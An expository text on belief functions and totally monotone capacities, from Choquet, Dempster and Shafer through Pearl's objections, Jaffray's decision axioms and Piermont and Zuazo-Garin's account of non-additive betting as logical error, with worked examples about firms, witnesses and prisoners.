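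If D(A) is given the likelihood v(A), then by the result for intersection-closed families, an extension exists exactly when v is totally monotone. This extension is unique on all events of the new space, and the probability of the new state A is the mass m(A). *Additive representations of non-additive measures and the Choquet integral* (1994) develops this correspondence for finite state spaces. For infinite state spaces, Petturiti and Vantaggi report a version with a finitely additive probability on the algebra generated by the events D(A).

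When M is closed under intersections, Cassese uses a smaller space whose only states are the measured events. For the three-state family, these new states are {2}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and W, with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. This is the four-state extension with the states renamed.

Cassese also proves that every function on an intersection-closed family, totally monotone or not, corresponds to a unique additive function on such a space. Total monotonicity is needed only to keep that additive function nonnegative. This explains why the signs of the masses determine whether an extension to a probability exists on the larger space, but not always whether one exists on the original space.

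In the larger space, D doesn't preserve unions. W is the union of {1, 2} and {2, 3}, but D(W) is larger than the union of D({1, 2}) and D({2, 3}) because it also contains {1, 3}. D doesn't preserve complements either. A subset that overlaps both A and its complement belongs to neither D(A) nor D(not A), which is why v(A) and v(not A) can sum to less than 1.

*Toward a Dempster-Shafer theory of concepts* (Frittella, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2019) uses an enlargement that preserves unions and complements. The new states are pairs (S, w), where S is a subset of W and w is a state in S. An event A becomes the set of all pairs whose second entry is in A. The pairs with the same S form a block, and each block has probability m(S). The set of pairs for A usually contains only part of some blocks, so it has no assigned probability. But the blocks it fully contains are those with S ⊆ A, and their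 probabilities sum to v(A).

Every totally monotone capacity on a finite state space is therefore the inner extension of a probability on some algebra, if we allow a larger state space. Dividing each block's probability among its pairs and then ignoring the first entry of each pair also gives a dominating probability on W. This is the same division of masses as in the result for complement-closed families.

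### What the new states could mean

In one interpretation, which Petturiti and Vantaggi adopt from Jaffray, an agent eventually learns that some event S has occurred but may never learn which state in S is the true one. A bet on A then pays only if S lies inside A. Petturiti and Vantaggi prove that likelihoods agree with some totally monotone capacity exactly when no combination of such bets is certain to lose. De Finetti's accuracy argument also applies if we score the likelihood of each event A against whether S lies inside A.

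Under these rules, the customer who was certain to make 0.4 from Dana can now lose money. He holds tickets on {1, 2} and {2, 3} and owes her payment on {2} and on W. If they learn only that W has occurred, his tickets pay nothing and he still owes her 1, so he loses 0.6 overall. This has probability 0.4, and in every other case he gains 0.4, so he makes nothing on average.

The same approach can evaluate bets with several payoffs. Suppose a bet pays 3 in state 1, 2 in state 2 and 1 in state 3. In the larger space, it pays the smallest amount possible given the true subset, which is 2 for {2} and {1, 2} and 1 for {2, 3} and W. Its expected value is

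$$0.2 \cdot 2 + 0.2 \cdot 2 + 0.2 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot 1 = 1.4.$$

The Choquet integral, the standard way to average payoffs with a capacity, gives the same answer without using subsets. It adds the likelihoods of receiving at least 1, at least 2 and at least 3, which are 1, 0.4 and 0. *Additive representations of non-additive measures and the Choquet integral* shows that, for every totally monotone capacity, this integral is an average of minimum payoffs.

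Another interpretation is that the agent has an ordinary probability but makes logical mistakes. In their 2022 draft, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show that if the data contain only bets on one statement at a time, an agent who reasons correctly but has totally monotone likelihoods can make exactly the same choices as one who has an additive probability but misunderstands some statements. The second agent handles "and" correctly but may think that "a or b wins" could be true when neither "a wins" nor "b wins" is. Their proof uses the subset space, where this happens at the new state {a, b}.

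Their 2023 version applies the idea to an urn with black and white balls in unknown proportion. Many people value a bet on either colour at less than half the prize, and a model with three states can explain why. In one state "the ball is white" is true, in another "the ball is not white" is true, and in the third neither is true. Suppose their probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A bet on either colour is then worth 0.4 of the prize, as it would be for someone who reasons correctly but whose likelihoods aren't additive.

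Bets on lists of statements can distinguish the two. In the 2022 draft, a list corresponds to the union of its statements' events, so a ticket on the list "the ball is white", "the ball is not white" pays if at least one of the statements is true. This ticket is worth 1 to the person who reasons correctly but only 0.8 to the one who allows for a state where neither is true.

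## Belief functions in Dempster and Shafer

Total monotonicity did not begin as a condition on likelihoods. The French mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced it in 1953–54 in a theory of capacities that grew out of electrostatics. The capacity of a conductor is the charge it holds at a fixed voltage. Like charges repel, so two bodies in contact hold less charge than they would far apart. For overlapping bodies A and B,

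$$C(A \cap B) \;\le\; C(A) + C(B) - C(A \cup B).$$

Similar inequalities hold for longer lists, with unions where total monotonicity has intersections. Choquet called such functions alternating of infinite order. If C is one of them and C(W) = 1, then v(A) = 1 − C(not A) is totally monotone.

Both conditions are easier to picture with random sets. Let S be a random nonempty subset of W. The probability that S overlaps A is an alternating function of A, and the probability that S lies inside A is totally monotone.

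### Dempster's multivalued mapping

The statistician Arthur Dempster came to these functions from a problem about inference. R. A. Fisher had tried to derive probabilities for an unknown quantity from data without assuming any probabilities beforehand. According to Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), Fisher's method needed continuous data, and Fisher suggested in 1957 that discrete data might support only intervals. Dempster developed that idea in the late 1960s.

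The general construction is in Dempster, *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967). It starts with a probability u on one space Y and a map Γ that sends each point of Y to a nonempty set of possible answers in another space W. The lower probability of an event A is the probability of the points that guarantee A, and the upper probability is the probability of the points that allow it:

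$$v(A) = u\{y : \Gamma(y) \subseteq A\}, \qquad \bar v(A) = u\{y : \Gamma(y) \cap A \neq \emptyset\}.$$

For example, suppose the town will award its building contract to firm a, b or c by one of three criteria. If it goes by price, a wins; if by speed, b or c wins; and if by local jobs, any of the three could win. Dana gives these criteria probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but she has no idea how the town would choose among the firms that a criterion leaves open.

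| Event | {a} | {b} | {c} | {a, b} | {a, c} | {b, c} | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower probability | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Upper probability | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

To see that the lower probability is totally monotone, let N(A) be the set of points that guarantee A. A point guarantees both A and B exactly when it guarantees A ∩ B, so N(A) ∩ N(B) = N(A ∩ B). A point that guarantees A or guarantees B also guarantees A ∪ B. Since u is a probability, inclusion–exclusion holds for it with equality, and therefore

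$$v\Big(\bigcup_i A_i\Big) \;\ge\; u\Big(\bigcup_i N(A_i)\Big) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq I} (-1)^{|I|+1}\, u\Big(\bigcap_{i \in I} N(A_i)\Big) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq I} (-1)^{|I|+1}\, v\Big(\bigcap_{i \in I} A_i\Big).$$

In the example, the inequality is strict for {b} and {c}, because the speed criterion guarantees "b or c" but neither firm alone. The proof doesn't use masses, so it also works when Y and W are infinite, provided u assigns a probability to each N(A).

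The upper probability satisfies Choquet's alternating inequalities. (Frittella and colleagues print these with the unions and intersections exchanged, which is wrong for three or more events. If every nonempty event has upper probability 1, their version for the three pairs of firms would require 1 ≤ 3 − 3 + 0.)

Dana would have an ordinary probability over the firms if she also knew how the town chooses under each criterion. Wagner (2013), in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, shows that the probabilities she could get by assuming some way of choosing under each criterion are exactly those that dominate v.

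He also gives a condition that selects one of them. Suppose Dana previously gave the firms probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and she judges that a criterion rules firms out without changing the odds among those that remain. She then divides the 0.3 for speed between b and c in the ratio 3 to 2, and the 0.2 for local jobs among all three firms in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2. The firms' resulting probabilities are 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16. If she lacks either the earlier probabilities or that judgement about the odds, Dempster's construction gives no reason to prefer this probability to the others.

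### A witness who is reliable with probability 0.8

Suppose a clerk tells Dana that firm a has won. She thinks the clerk is reliable with probability 0.8, meaning that he knows the result and reports it. If he is unreliable, she learns nothing from his statement, though it might still be true. So "reliable" maps to {a}, which gets mass 0.8, and "unreliable" maps to W, which gets mass 0.2.

This gives {a} a lower probability of 0.8 and an upper probability of 1. The event {b, c} has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.2.

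The example also shows that an extension can exist and still misrepresent someone's beliefs. If an analyst measured only {a}, ∅ and W, the likelihoods 0.8, 0 and 1 would have an extension, and every extension would give {b, c} probability 0.2. But that 0.2 is the chance that the clerk's statement is worthless, which differs from the chance that it is false. The analyst would discover the difference by measuring {b, c} as well.

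Shafer traces this kind of calculation to George Hooper, an English bishop who published rules for testimony in 1699. If two independent witnesses, each reliable with probability 0.8, both report that a won, the chance that neither is reliable is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so belief in a rises from 0.8 with one witness to 0.96 with two. If a single witness only passes on what an equally reliable colleague told him, belief in a falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

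For a single witness with reliability p, Shafer calls −log(1 − p) the weight of evidence. Unlike degrees of belief, these weights add when independent witnesses agree. With natural logarithms, the weight is about 1.6 for one clerk and 3.2 for two who agree.

### Shafer's axioms

Glenn Shafer took Dempster's course at Harvard in 1971 and then tried to build a theory of belief from Dempster's lower probabilities. By his own account, he found the rules of probability convincing for frequencies and objective chances but not for degrees of belief. He wanted axioms for belief as self-contained as Kolmogorov's axioms for probability. Dempster had noticed that his lower probabilities satisfy the inclusion–exclusion inequalities, and Shafer made these inequalities his starting point.

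Shafer's book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976) defines a belief function on a finite state space as a totally monotone function with v(∅) = 0 and v(W) = 1. The definition does not require a second space or a map, or assume that the answers have an unknown probability. Dana can therefore have a degree of belief of 0.8 that firm a won even if there is no "true" probability for 0.8 to approximate. Lecture slides from NC State University (2022) describe Shafer's belief function as "its own thing", independent of any probability bounds.

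Shafer justifies these inequalities for degrees of belief by supposing that a person distributes a fixed amount of belief, and may commit some of it to a group of possibilities without dividing it further. If she commits a portion to both A and B, she also commits it to A ∩ B, and if she commits a portion to either one, she also commits it to A ∪ B. This is the same argument as for Dempster's mapping, with portions of belief in place of the points of Y.

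One might not accept the argument's consequences at first. Suppose Dana has a degree of belief of 1/2 in each pair of the firms a, b and c. The three portions add up to 1.5, but she has only 1 to distribute, so they must overlap. Any belief committed to both "a or b" and "b or c" is committed to b, and the same holds for the other pairs, so her degrees of belief in the three single firms must sum to at least 0.5. If she says she has no belief in any single firm, she isn't distributing belief in Shafer's sense.

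The axioms don't determine how much belief a given piece of evidence deserves. After the psychologists David Krantz and Amos Tversky pressed him on what scale he was using, Shafer proposed comparing evidence with a coded message. Someone draws a code at random, with known probabilities, and sends a message in it. Dana sees the message but doesn't know which code was drawn. The message would mean "a won" under some codes, "b or c won" under others, and nothing informative under the rest. She assigns each meaning the total probability of the codes that give it. Known probabilities thus again serve as a standard of comparison, but they are probabilities of codes, and the firms still have no probabilities.

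### Allocations of probability and infinite spaces

The idea of distributing belief is also a theorem. Shafer (1979), in *Allocations of Probability*, proves that every belief function on an algebra of events has a representation of this kind, even if the algebra is infinite. An allocation ρ sends each event to the portion of belief committed to it. The portions form a probability algebra, which means that one can join them, take their overlaps and complements, and measure their size with an additive measure μ. The allocation satisfies

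$$\rho(\emptyset) = 0, \qquad \rho(W) = 1, \qquad \rho(A \cap B) = \rho(A) \wedge \rho(B), \qquad v(A) = \mu(\rho(A)),$$

where 0 is the empty portion, 1 is all the belief there is, and ∧ means overlap. There is no matching rule for unions, because belief in A ∪ B can include a portion committed to neither A nor B. If there were one, v would be additive.

One can choose the probability algebra so that only the empty portion has size 0 and the size of a union of disjoint portions is the sum of their sizes, however many there are. On a finite state space, the portions are collections of focal elements, and μ adds their masses. The theorem follows from a representation by Choquet or from more elementary work by André Revuz and Honeycutt. Shafer proved it in his 1973 dissertation and discovered a couple of years later that Revuz, a student of Choquet, had published it long before.

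Infinite spaces need this more abstract representation because the mass function can be zero on every set. Dempster, in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Generated by a Random Closed Interval* (1968), studies models in which the set of possible answers is an interval, and applies them to the unknown chance of a success. Suppose a coin has an unknown chance θ of landing heads, and model a toss by drawing a number U uniformly between 0 and 1, with heads whenever U is at most θ. If the coin is tossed once and lands heads, we learn only that θ lies between U and 1.

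If U keeps its uniform distribution, as it does in Dempster's models of this kind, the degree of belief that θ is at least t is the probability that U is at least t, which is 1 − t. So the belief that θ is at least 1/2 is 1/2, and the belief that θ is at most 1/2 is 0. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would give a probability of 3/4 to θ being at least 1/2. Each particular interval from U to 1 has probability 0, so these values cannot be obtained by summing masses.

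On an infinite state space, a belief function may have no focal element even though all the belief is committed. For example, let the states be the natural numbers, and give an event belief 1 if it leaves out only finitely many numbers and 0 otherwise. This function is totally monotone. It represents certainty that the true number exceeds 1, that it exceeds 2, and so on. No number satisfies all of these conditions, so there is no most specific event to which the belief can be assigned.

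A belief function is continuous if, whenever events shrink step by step, the belief in their intersection equals the limit of the beliefs in the events. Condensability extends this requirement to shrinking families that may be too large to arrange in a sequence. Length on the interval from 0 to 1 is continuous but not condensable. Removing any finite number of points leaves a set of length 1, but the sets formed this way have no point in common. The belief function from the coin toss is condensable.

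Petturiti and Vantaggi note that, on any state space, a belief function on an algebra extends to all subsets because its inner extension is again a belief function. Shafer shows how to extend belief functions that are continuous or condensable.

No countably additive measure on all subsets of the interval both agrees with length and is translation invariant. The inner extension of length has both properties, and it is also totally monotone and continuous. It is not additive, however, and it assigns 0 to some sets as well as to their complements.

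### Belief as a partly measured probability

On a finite space, the inner extension of a probability on an algebra is always totally monotone, so it is a belief function. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern used this fact to connect probability theory with the theory of belief functions. Dempster's construction gives the inner extension when the points of Y are the atoms of the algebra and each atom is mapped to the set of states it contains. The focal elements are then atoms, so they are disjoint.

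The converse also holds. If the focal elements of a belief function are disjoint, we can treat each as an atom whose probability is its mass and put any remaining states in one more atom with probability 0. The inner extension of this probability is the original belief function. So on a fixed finite state space, the inner extensions of probabilities are exactly the belief functions with disjoint focal elements.

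The clerk's testimony isn't of this kind, because {a} and W overlap. Fagin and Halpern showed that one can still represent it on a larger state space, such as the one described earlier that pairs each state with a set containing it. Here four states are enough. In one, the clerk is reliable and a won. In the other three, he is unreliable and the winner is a, b or c. Dana knows that the first state has probability 0.8 and that the other three have a total probability of 0.2. "Firm a won" consists of two states, and the largest event inside it with a known probability is the state in which the clerk is reliable, so the inner extension of "Firm a won" is 0.8.

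This makes a belief function look like just an ordinary probability that someone has only partly measured. On that view, 0.8 is a lower bound on the probability that a won. Shafer rejected this view, and most of the later dispute about belief functions concerns whether he was right.

### A lower bound or the strength of evidence

Every belief function gives each event the smallest value that any dominating probability gives it. On a finite space, a probability reaches that minimum for an event A by assigning the mass of each focal element to one of the element's states, outside A if possible. The dispute is over whether there is an unknown probability for these values to bound, which the mathematics alone can't settle.

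Suppose 100 voters have each chosen a firm. Forty ballots are for a, 30 for b and 10 for c, while the other 20 are too smudged to tell anything except that they aren't for a. The masses are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 on the single firms and 0.2 on {b, c}. Firm b's true share lies between its belief, 0.3, and its upper value, 0.5. Cuzzolin (2018), in *Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory*, cites a general result that missing data lead to sets of probabilities of this type, though he calls interpreting belief functions as sets of probabilities "rather controversial".

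The clerk's 0.8, by contrast, might come from his record on hundreds of unrelated questions. The link between his being reliable and firm a having won holds only for today's statement, so there need not be a series of contracts in which firm a wins at least 80% of the time. Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), calls such a link "transitory" and bases his objections to the competing interpretations on it.

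Another problem for the lower-bound reading is that lower bounds on probabilities needn't be totally monotone. The philosopher and statistician Peter Walley treats the lower probability of A as the highest price a person would pay for a ticket on A. Wagner explains that coherence requires only that each event's price equal its lowest probability among all the probability measures that give every event at least its price. Paying nothing for a ticket on a single firm and up to 1/2 for a ticket on any pair meets this requirement. These prices are the exact lower bounds for someone who knows only that no firm's chance exceeds 1/2, but Shafer's argument about portions of belief ruled them out.

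So if belief functions are meant as lower bounds, total monotonicity excludes some perfectly good bounds for no apparent reason. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, uses the same example and argues that the problem is common. He considers it most serious for conditional information. Suppose Dana thinks that firm a has a 0.7 chance of winning if the council approves a new budget and a 0.9 chance if it doesn't, and she has no idea which it will do. The lower bounds are:

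| Event | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Any single combination of budget decision and result for a | 0 |
| a wins | 0.7 |
| a loses | 0.1 |
| approved and a wins, or rejected and a loses | 0.1 |
| approved and a loses, or rejected and a wins | 0.3 |

Each single combination has belief 0, so each of the four pairs would need a mass equal to its lower bound. Those masses sum to 1.2, so no belief function gives these values. Pearl regards conditional judgements as the basic form of human knowledge. For example, an expert may know how often a disease causes a symptom without knowing how common the disease is.

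Pearl interprets a degree of belief as the probability that the evidence proves a statement, which can be much lower than the probability that the statement is true. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter tosses a fair coin and guesses ham on heads and turkey on tails. Paul's chance of winning is 1/2, but neither heads nor tails guarantees a win, so his degree of belief in winning is 0. If Mary tells him that the sandwich is ham, his degree of belief rises to 1/2, because heads would now guarantee a win. It also rises to 1/2 if she tells him that the sandwich is turkey.

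Someone who acted on these degrees of belief would pay for information about the sandwich that is useless to him. Pearl concludes that belief functions can't directly guide decisions. He would use the probability of proof only for questions about necessity, such as how likely it is that a shortage will force a builder to change a design.

The belief is 0 because the probabilities that dominate Paul's belief function include ones in which the coin and the sandwich are linked so that Peter always guesses wrong. Paul knows that there is no such link, but the belief function cannot represent that knowledge. As with the four-colour urn, beliefs of 1/2 in heads, in winning and in their opposites would leave only single states as focal elements, so he would need a definite probability for ham. The example shows how much a belief function can leave out, and Paul's is the wrong summary of what he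 knows for valuing the bet.

### Learning something new

The two readings also lead to different rules for updating on new information. Pearl's example is the three prisoners problem. One of Art, Bob and Carl will be executed, each with probability 1/3. A guard who knows which one agrees to tell Art the name of another prisoner who will go free, and he names Carl. If Art is to be executed, the guard could have named either Bob or Carl, and Art doesn't know how the guard would choose between them.

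On the lower-bound reading, one updates each possible probability separately. If the guard always names Carl when he can, Art's chance of execution becomes 1/2. If he names Carl only when he must, it becomes 0. The result is an interval from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's formula for learning that an event E is true is instead

$$v(A \mid E) = \frac{v(A \cup \bar E) - v(\bar E)}{1 - v(\bar E)},$$

where Ē is the complement of E. It gives exactly 1/2 for both the belief and the upper value. The same happens if the guard names Bob, so Art's belief that he will die rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever he hears. Pearl objects that the interval vanishes although Art has learned nothing about how the guard chooses. He also objects that a belief shouldn't rise on every possible answer, since it ought to lie somewhere between the values it would take after each of them.

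Updating each probability separately doesn't fully avoid this second problem. Art's upper bound also goes from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears, and his lower bound drops from 1/3 to 0. Shafer credits Nic Wilson, another participant in the discussion, with pointing out that sets of probabilities violate the principle too. Shafer adds that the principle is compelling only if one knows in advance which answers are possible, which is not so for much everyday evidence. But the possible answers are known in the stories about the prisoners and the sandwich, and Shafer concedes that in such cases it seems odd for a belief not to have risen already. His reply therefore narrows Pearl's objection but doesn't answer it for these two stories.

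Dempster's rule of combination, which merges belief functions from independent sources, shows most clearly that the two readings can't both hold. It multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the overlap of the two focal elements. It discards the products with no overlap and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Suppose Dana gave each firm probability 1/3 before hearing the clerk. Combining this with his testimony leaves 1/3 on a and 1/15 on each of b and c, so after rescaling, the probability of a is 5/7, or about 0.71. If she had initially given a only 0.01, the result would be below 0.05. Neither result could occur if 0.8 were a lower bound on the probability that a won, given everything Dana knows. Both make sense if 0.8 describes the testimony alone, because an unlikely report is a reason to doubt the clerk.

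Halpern and Fagin trace many of the published objections to a confusion between these two readings. If a belief function is a generalised probability, it makes sense to update it on new information but not to combine it with another by Dempster's rule. Combining makes sense if the belief function represents evidence, which then acts as a function that turns one probability into another. The clerk's testimony, for instance, multiplies the odds of b against a by 0.2, whatever they were before. This diagnosis fits both examples above, since Dempster's formula gives wrong results for the prisoners if the values are read as bounds, and the clerk's 0.8 stops being a valid bound once Dana has other evidence.

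Pearl reached a similar conclusion about where belief functions are useful. He thought they gave people a rich language for reporting evidence, but that pooling evidence with them was appropriate only if one then used the result to update an ordinary probability or a set of plain facts. Even for that purpose, he saw likelihoods, which measure how strongly each state predicts the evidence, as a simpler alternative. They are a serious alternative because, when one combines a belief function with an ordinary probability, each state's probability changes in proportion to its upper value, and the belief function's other values don't affect the result. Pearl (1999) later told colleagues that the "probability of necessity" interpretation had resolved all his difficulties with the theory.

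Shafer replies that this takes the prior probability for granted. Dana may have no good reason to give each firm 1/3, and Shafer recommends belief functions when no convincing probability is available. One of his examples was his farmhouse in Kansas, which earlier owners had built in stages. He wanted to know which of two rooms was the original, and he had hints from the ceiling, the crawl space and the neighbours, but there was no statistical model for such evidence. He analysed it with both belief functions and Bayesian probabilities, and he regarded each analysis as an argument that might or might not persuade.

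Shafer also objects that a bound on a frequency presupposes a correct class of cases in which to count. For example, the burglary rate for Los Angeles may be of little use in judging the risk to one house on one sunny afternoon. Walley's prices avoid that assumption, but Shafer considers them incomplete as a theory of evidence because they don't show what evidence a person used to set them.

Shafer's account has a gap too, because coded messages explain why degrees of belief should be totally monotone but not why Dana should pay 0.8 for a ticket on firm a. In 1982 Shafer wrote a paper on decisions that proposed scoring actions by how well they achieve a person's goals, but it was not published until 2016. Others took up the question of choice, including Jean-Yves Jaffray, who began in the late 1980s.

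## Preference axioms for total monotonicity, and whether people satisfy them

Jaffray asked how someone should choose when all she knows about the results of her options is a belief function. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) gives an example with three states, where the evidence puts mass 0.4 on {1}, 0.2 on {1, 2}, 0.1 on {3} and 0.3 on W. One act pays 37, 25 and 23 units of utility in states 1, 2 and 3. Its payoff is therefore 37 with mass 0.4, either 37 or 25 with mass 0.2, 23 with mass 0.1, and any of the three with mass 0.3. Jaffray treated such a list of payoff sets and their masses as a kind of lottery.

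In 1989 he applied to these lotteries the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern had used for ordinary ones. Preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous. They must also satisfy independence: if Dana prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after a coin with known odds mixes each of them with the same third lottery. The axioms hold exactly when she values a lottery at

$$U = \sum_{A} m(A)\,U(A),$$

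where U(A) is what it is worth to her to know only that the payoff lies in A.

This leaves one number to find for every set of payoffs. Jaffray reduced the task with a dominance axiom, under which a set A is at least as good as a set B if A's worst payoff is at least as good as B's worst and A's best is at least as good as B's best. He argued that one can construct two acts, one with payoffs in A and the other with payoffs in B, such that the first does at least as well in every state. The first act should then be at least as good whatever the evidence about the states.

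U(A) now depends only on the worst and best payoffs in A. Jaffray described the dependence with a pessimism index α. Dana is indifferent between knowing only that the payoff lies between these two and a lottery that gives the worst with probability α and the best otherwise. The index can vary with the two payoffs, but the simplest case keeps it constant. Here is the first act beside another from the same example:

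| Payoffs in states 1, 2, 3 | Average of worst payoffs | Average of best payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 37, 25, 23 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| 22, 76, 25 | 22.3 | 49.3 |

The 29 is 0.4·37 + 0.2·25 + 0.1·23 + 0.3·23. Dana prefers the first act if α is above about 0.67 and the second if α is lower.

The dominance axiom excludes a popular alternative due to Philippe Smets, which divides each mass equally among the states in its focal element. Under that rule, the acts are worth 31.8 and 33.4. But these values can change if the analyst splits one state into two, even when the split does not affect the payoffs.

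### When betting prices equal degrees of belief

For a bet that pays 1 on A and 0 otherwise, the average of the worst payoffs is the total mass inside A, which is v(A). Dana's betting prices therefore equal her degrees of belief if α is 1, which fills the gap in Shafer's account, but they can differ if α is less than 1. The clerk's testimony gives belief 0.8 that firm a won and leaves the other 0.2 uncommitted. Dana pays 0.8 for the ticket if α is 1, but 0.8 + 0.3·0.2 = 0.86 if α is 0.7. So someone can hold a belief function and bet by Jaffray's axioms without having totally monotone betting prices.

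When α is 1, the value of an act with several payoffs is its Choquet integral. A focal element S lies inside the event "the act pays at least t" exactly when the worst payoff in S is at least t, so the likelihood of that event is the total mass of the focal elements that meet this condition. Summing over the payoff levels counts each focal element's worst payoff once, weighted by its mass. For the first act, this gives 23 + 2·0.6 + 12·0.4 = 29 again.

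When some masses are negative, the integral still equals the weighted sum of minima, but the sum is no longer an average, so it can't be explained as a cautious person averaging worst cases. In *Additive representations of non-additive measures and the Choquet integral*, Gilboa and Schmeidler show that the integral for any capacity is the difference between two terms, each a minimum of ordinary integrals over a set of additive measures. Separating the positive masses from the negative ones gives two such terms. For example, the capacity that earlier satisfied every two-event inequality had mass −0.3 on W. For an act that pays 3, 2 and 1, the positive masses contribute 2.1 and the negative mass subtracts 0.3, so the act is worth 1.8.

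### Why anyone would choose this way

Jaffray's defense of independence relies on the lower-bound reading of belief functions. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) stresses this reliance and bases its own axioms on Dempster's rule of combination instead. Its theory assigns an interval of utilities to an option, whereas Jaffray's assigns a number. Anyone who rejects the lower-bound reading, as Shafer does, needs either an alternative like this one or another argument for independence.

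In later work, Jaffray and Peter Wakker started one step further back, with a source of known probabilities and a mapping like Dempster's. They assumed that two acts are equally good whenever they produce the same masses on the same sets of payoffs. They derived the same criterion from this assumption, continuity, and a weakened form of Savage's sure-thing principle. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* describes a later theorem by Zhou and colleagues as the closest counterpart to Savage's, because the theorem derives both the utilities and a unique belief function from preferences among acts, but says that its axioms are technical and hard to interpret.

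The assumption about equal masses is the most questionable. In Pearl's sandwich story, with the coin as the source, all the mass lies on the set {win, lose}. Under the assumption, Paul must value his bet the same as a bet on something he knows nothing about, even though his chance of winning is 1/2. That value is 0 if α is 1 and 0.3 if α is 0.7.

Sujoy Mukerji's 1997 model attributes ambiguity aversion to the way the agent reasons. As Piermont and Zuazo-Garin summarise it, the agent thinks in a state space finer than the one that determines payoffs, and a map links the two. Ambiguity aversion can arise when the map doesn't respect "or". For example, Dana can work out that b or c wins under the speed criterion, but not which one, so her price for that pair exceeds the sum of her prices for b and c. Her probabilities for the three award criteria remain additive, and the non-additivity comes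 from how far she can trace the criteria's consequences.

### Strong Monotonicity

Each of these theories starts from a particular form of evidence. In Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's December 2022 draft, the evidence is bets on lists of statements. The draft's first five axioms again lead to a ranking by payoff times likelihood, and the sixth, Strong Monotonicity, makes the likelihoods additive.

Suppose a bet on the statement p is worth 0.5, a bet on q is worth 0.6, and a bet on the list of both, which pays if at least one is true, is worth 0.8. If a probability lies behind these values, they determine everything:

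| | q true | q false |
|---|---|---|
| p true | 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| p false | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |

Nobody has bet on "p and q". The bets measure unions, and the overlap comes from subtraction. For lists Φ₁, …, Φₙ, the general formula is

$$\kappa(\Phi_1,\dots,\Phi_n) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq I \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\}} (-1)^{|I|+1}\, v\Big(\bigcup_{i\in I}\Phi_i\Big),$$

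where v(Φ) is the likelihood that at least one statement in Φ is true. Strong Monotonicity requires κ never to be negative and never to fall when the lists grow. Theorem 2 in the draft makes this the condition for the likelihoods to come from a finitely additive measure.

To see the link with total monotonicity, take any list K contained in every Φᵢ. Since κ(K, …, K) = v(K), the axiom gives

$$v(K) \;\le\; \sum_{\emptyset \neq I} (-1)^{|I|+1}\, v\Big(\bigcup_{i\in I}\Phi_i\Big).$$

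Compared with total monotonicity, unions and intersections have changed places and the inequality points the other way. This is Choquet's alternating condition.

With finitely many statements, one can check the theorem by hand. Let S be any nonempty set of statements and N the rest. The probability that exactly the statements in S are true must be κ of the collection of lists N ∪ {s}, with one list for each s in S, minus v(N). Each of those lists contains N, so Strong Monotonicity makes the difference nonnegative. When S = {p}, the difference is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The remaining probability, 1 minus the likelihood of the full list, goes to the state where every statement is false.

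These probabilities reproduce every betting value. They need no extra condition like the one on covered events, because every pattern of true and false statements has its own state, to which its probability can be assigned. Perceived implications need no separate treatment either. If Dana thinks that p implies q, adding p to a bet on q doesn't change the bet's value, so "p without q" gets probability 0.

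Longer lists matter here too. Let three statements be worth 0.4 each, every two of them 0.8, and all three together 1. Every two statements have an overlap of 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0. But the probability that all three are true would be

$$3(0.4) - 3(0.8) + 1 = -0.2.$$

The same conflict appears without the long formula. The third statement overlaps the list of the first two by 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, but it overlaps neither of the two separately.

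Strong Monotonicity is hard to find compelling in advance as a principle of choice. For ten statements it contains 1,023 such inequalities, one for each nonempty S, and together with the limit of 1 on the full list they amount to assuming that the probability exists. The axiom is mainly useful as a diagnostic, because an analyst can compute the quantity in each inequality from betting values and see which combination of statements makes an inequality fail.

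### Odd beliefs or odd logic

If the analyst sees only bets on single statements, even a clear failure of additivity can be explained in two ways. The person may use sound logic and have a totally monotone capacity, or may have an additive probability but misunderstand "or" and "not". Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's 2020 version and the 2022 draft both give these two explanations.

If the agent can misunderstand "and" as well, an additive probability can explain any capacity. Suppose Dana prices a bet on rain tomorrow at 0.6 and a bet on no rain also at 0.6. They aren't totally monotone, since the prices of two disjoint events sum to more than 1. We can treat a state as a list of the statements she takes to be true in it. If we draw a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and put every statement priced at r or more in the state, the chance that a statement is in the state equals its price. A statement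 never has a lower price than one that implies it, so the state also contains everything its statements individually imply. Dana has an ordinary probability over these states, and she fails only to combine statements. With probability 0.6, her state contains both "it will rain" and "it won't rain", but it never contains "it will rain and it won't".

Such bets therefore don't show that people have irrational beliefs. An experimenter who attributes them to non-additive beliefs assumes that the subjects understand the statements as she does, while one who attributes them to a logical error assumes that the subjects' probabilities are additive. The two problems need different remedies, since practice with frequencies won't help someone who misreads "or".

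Bets on lists can do better, as Piermont and Zuazo-Garin show with the Linda experiment. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told subjects about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with discrimination and social justice. Eighty-five percent of subjects ranked "Linda is active in the feminist movement" as most likely, "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" second, and "Linda is a bank teller" last. No capacity gives that ranking if the subjects read the statements literally, because a conjunction can't be more likely than one of its parts.

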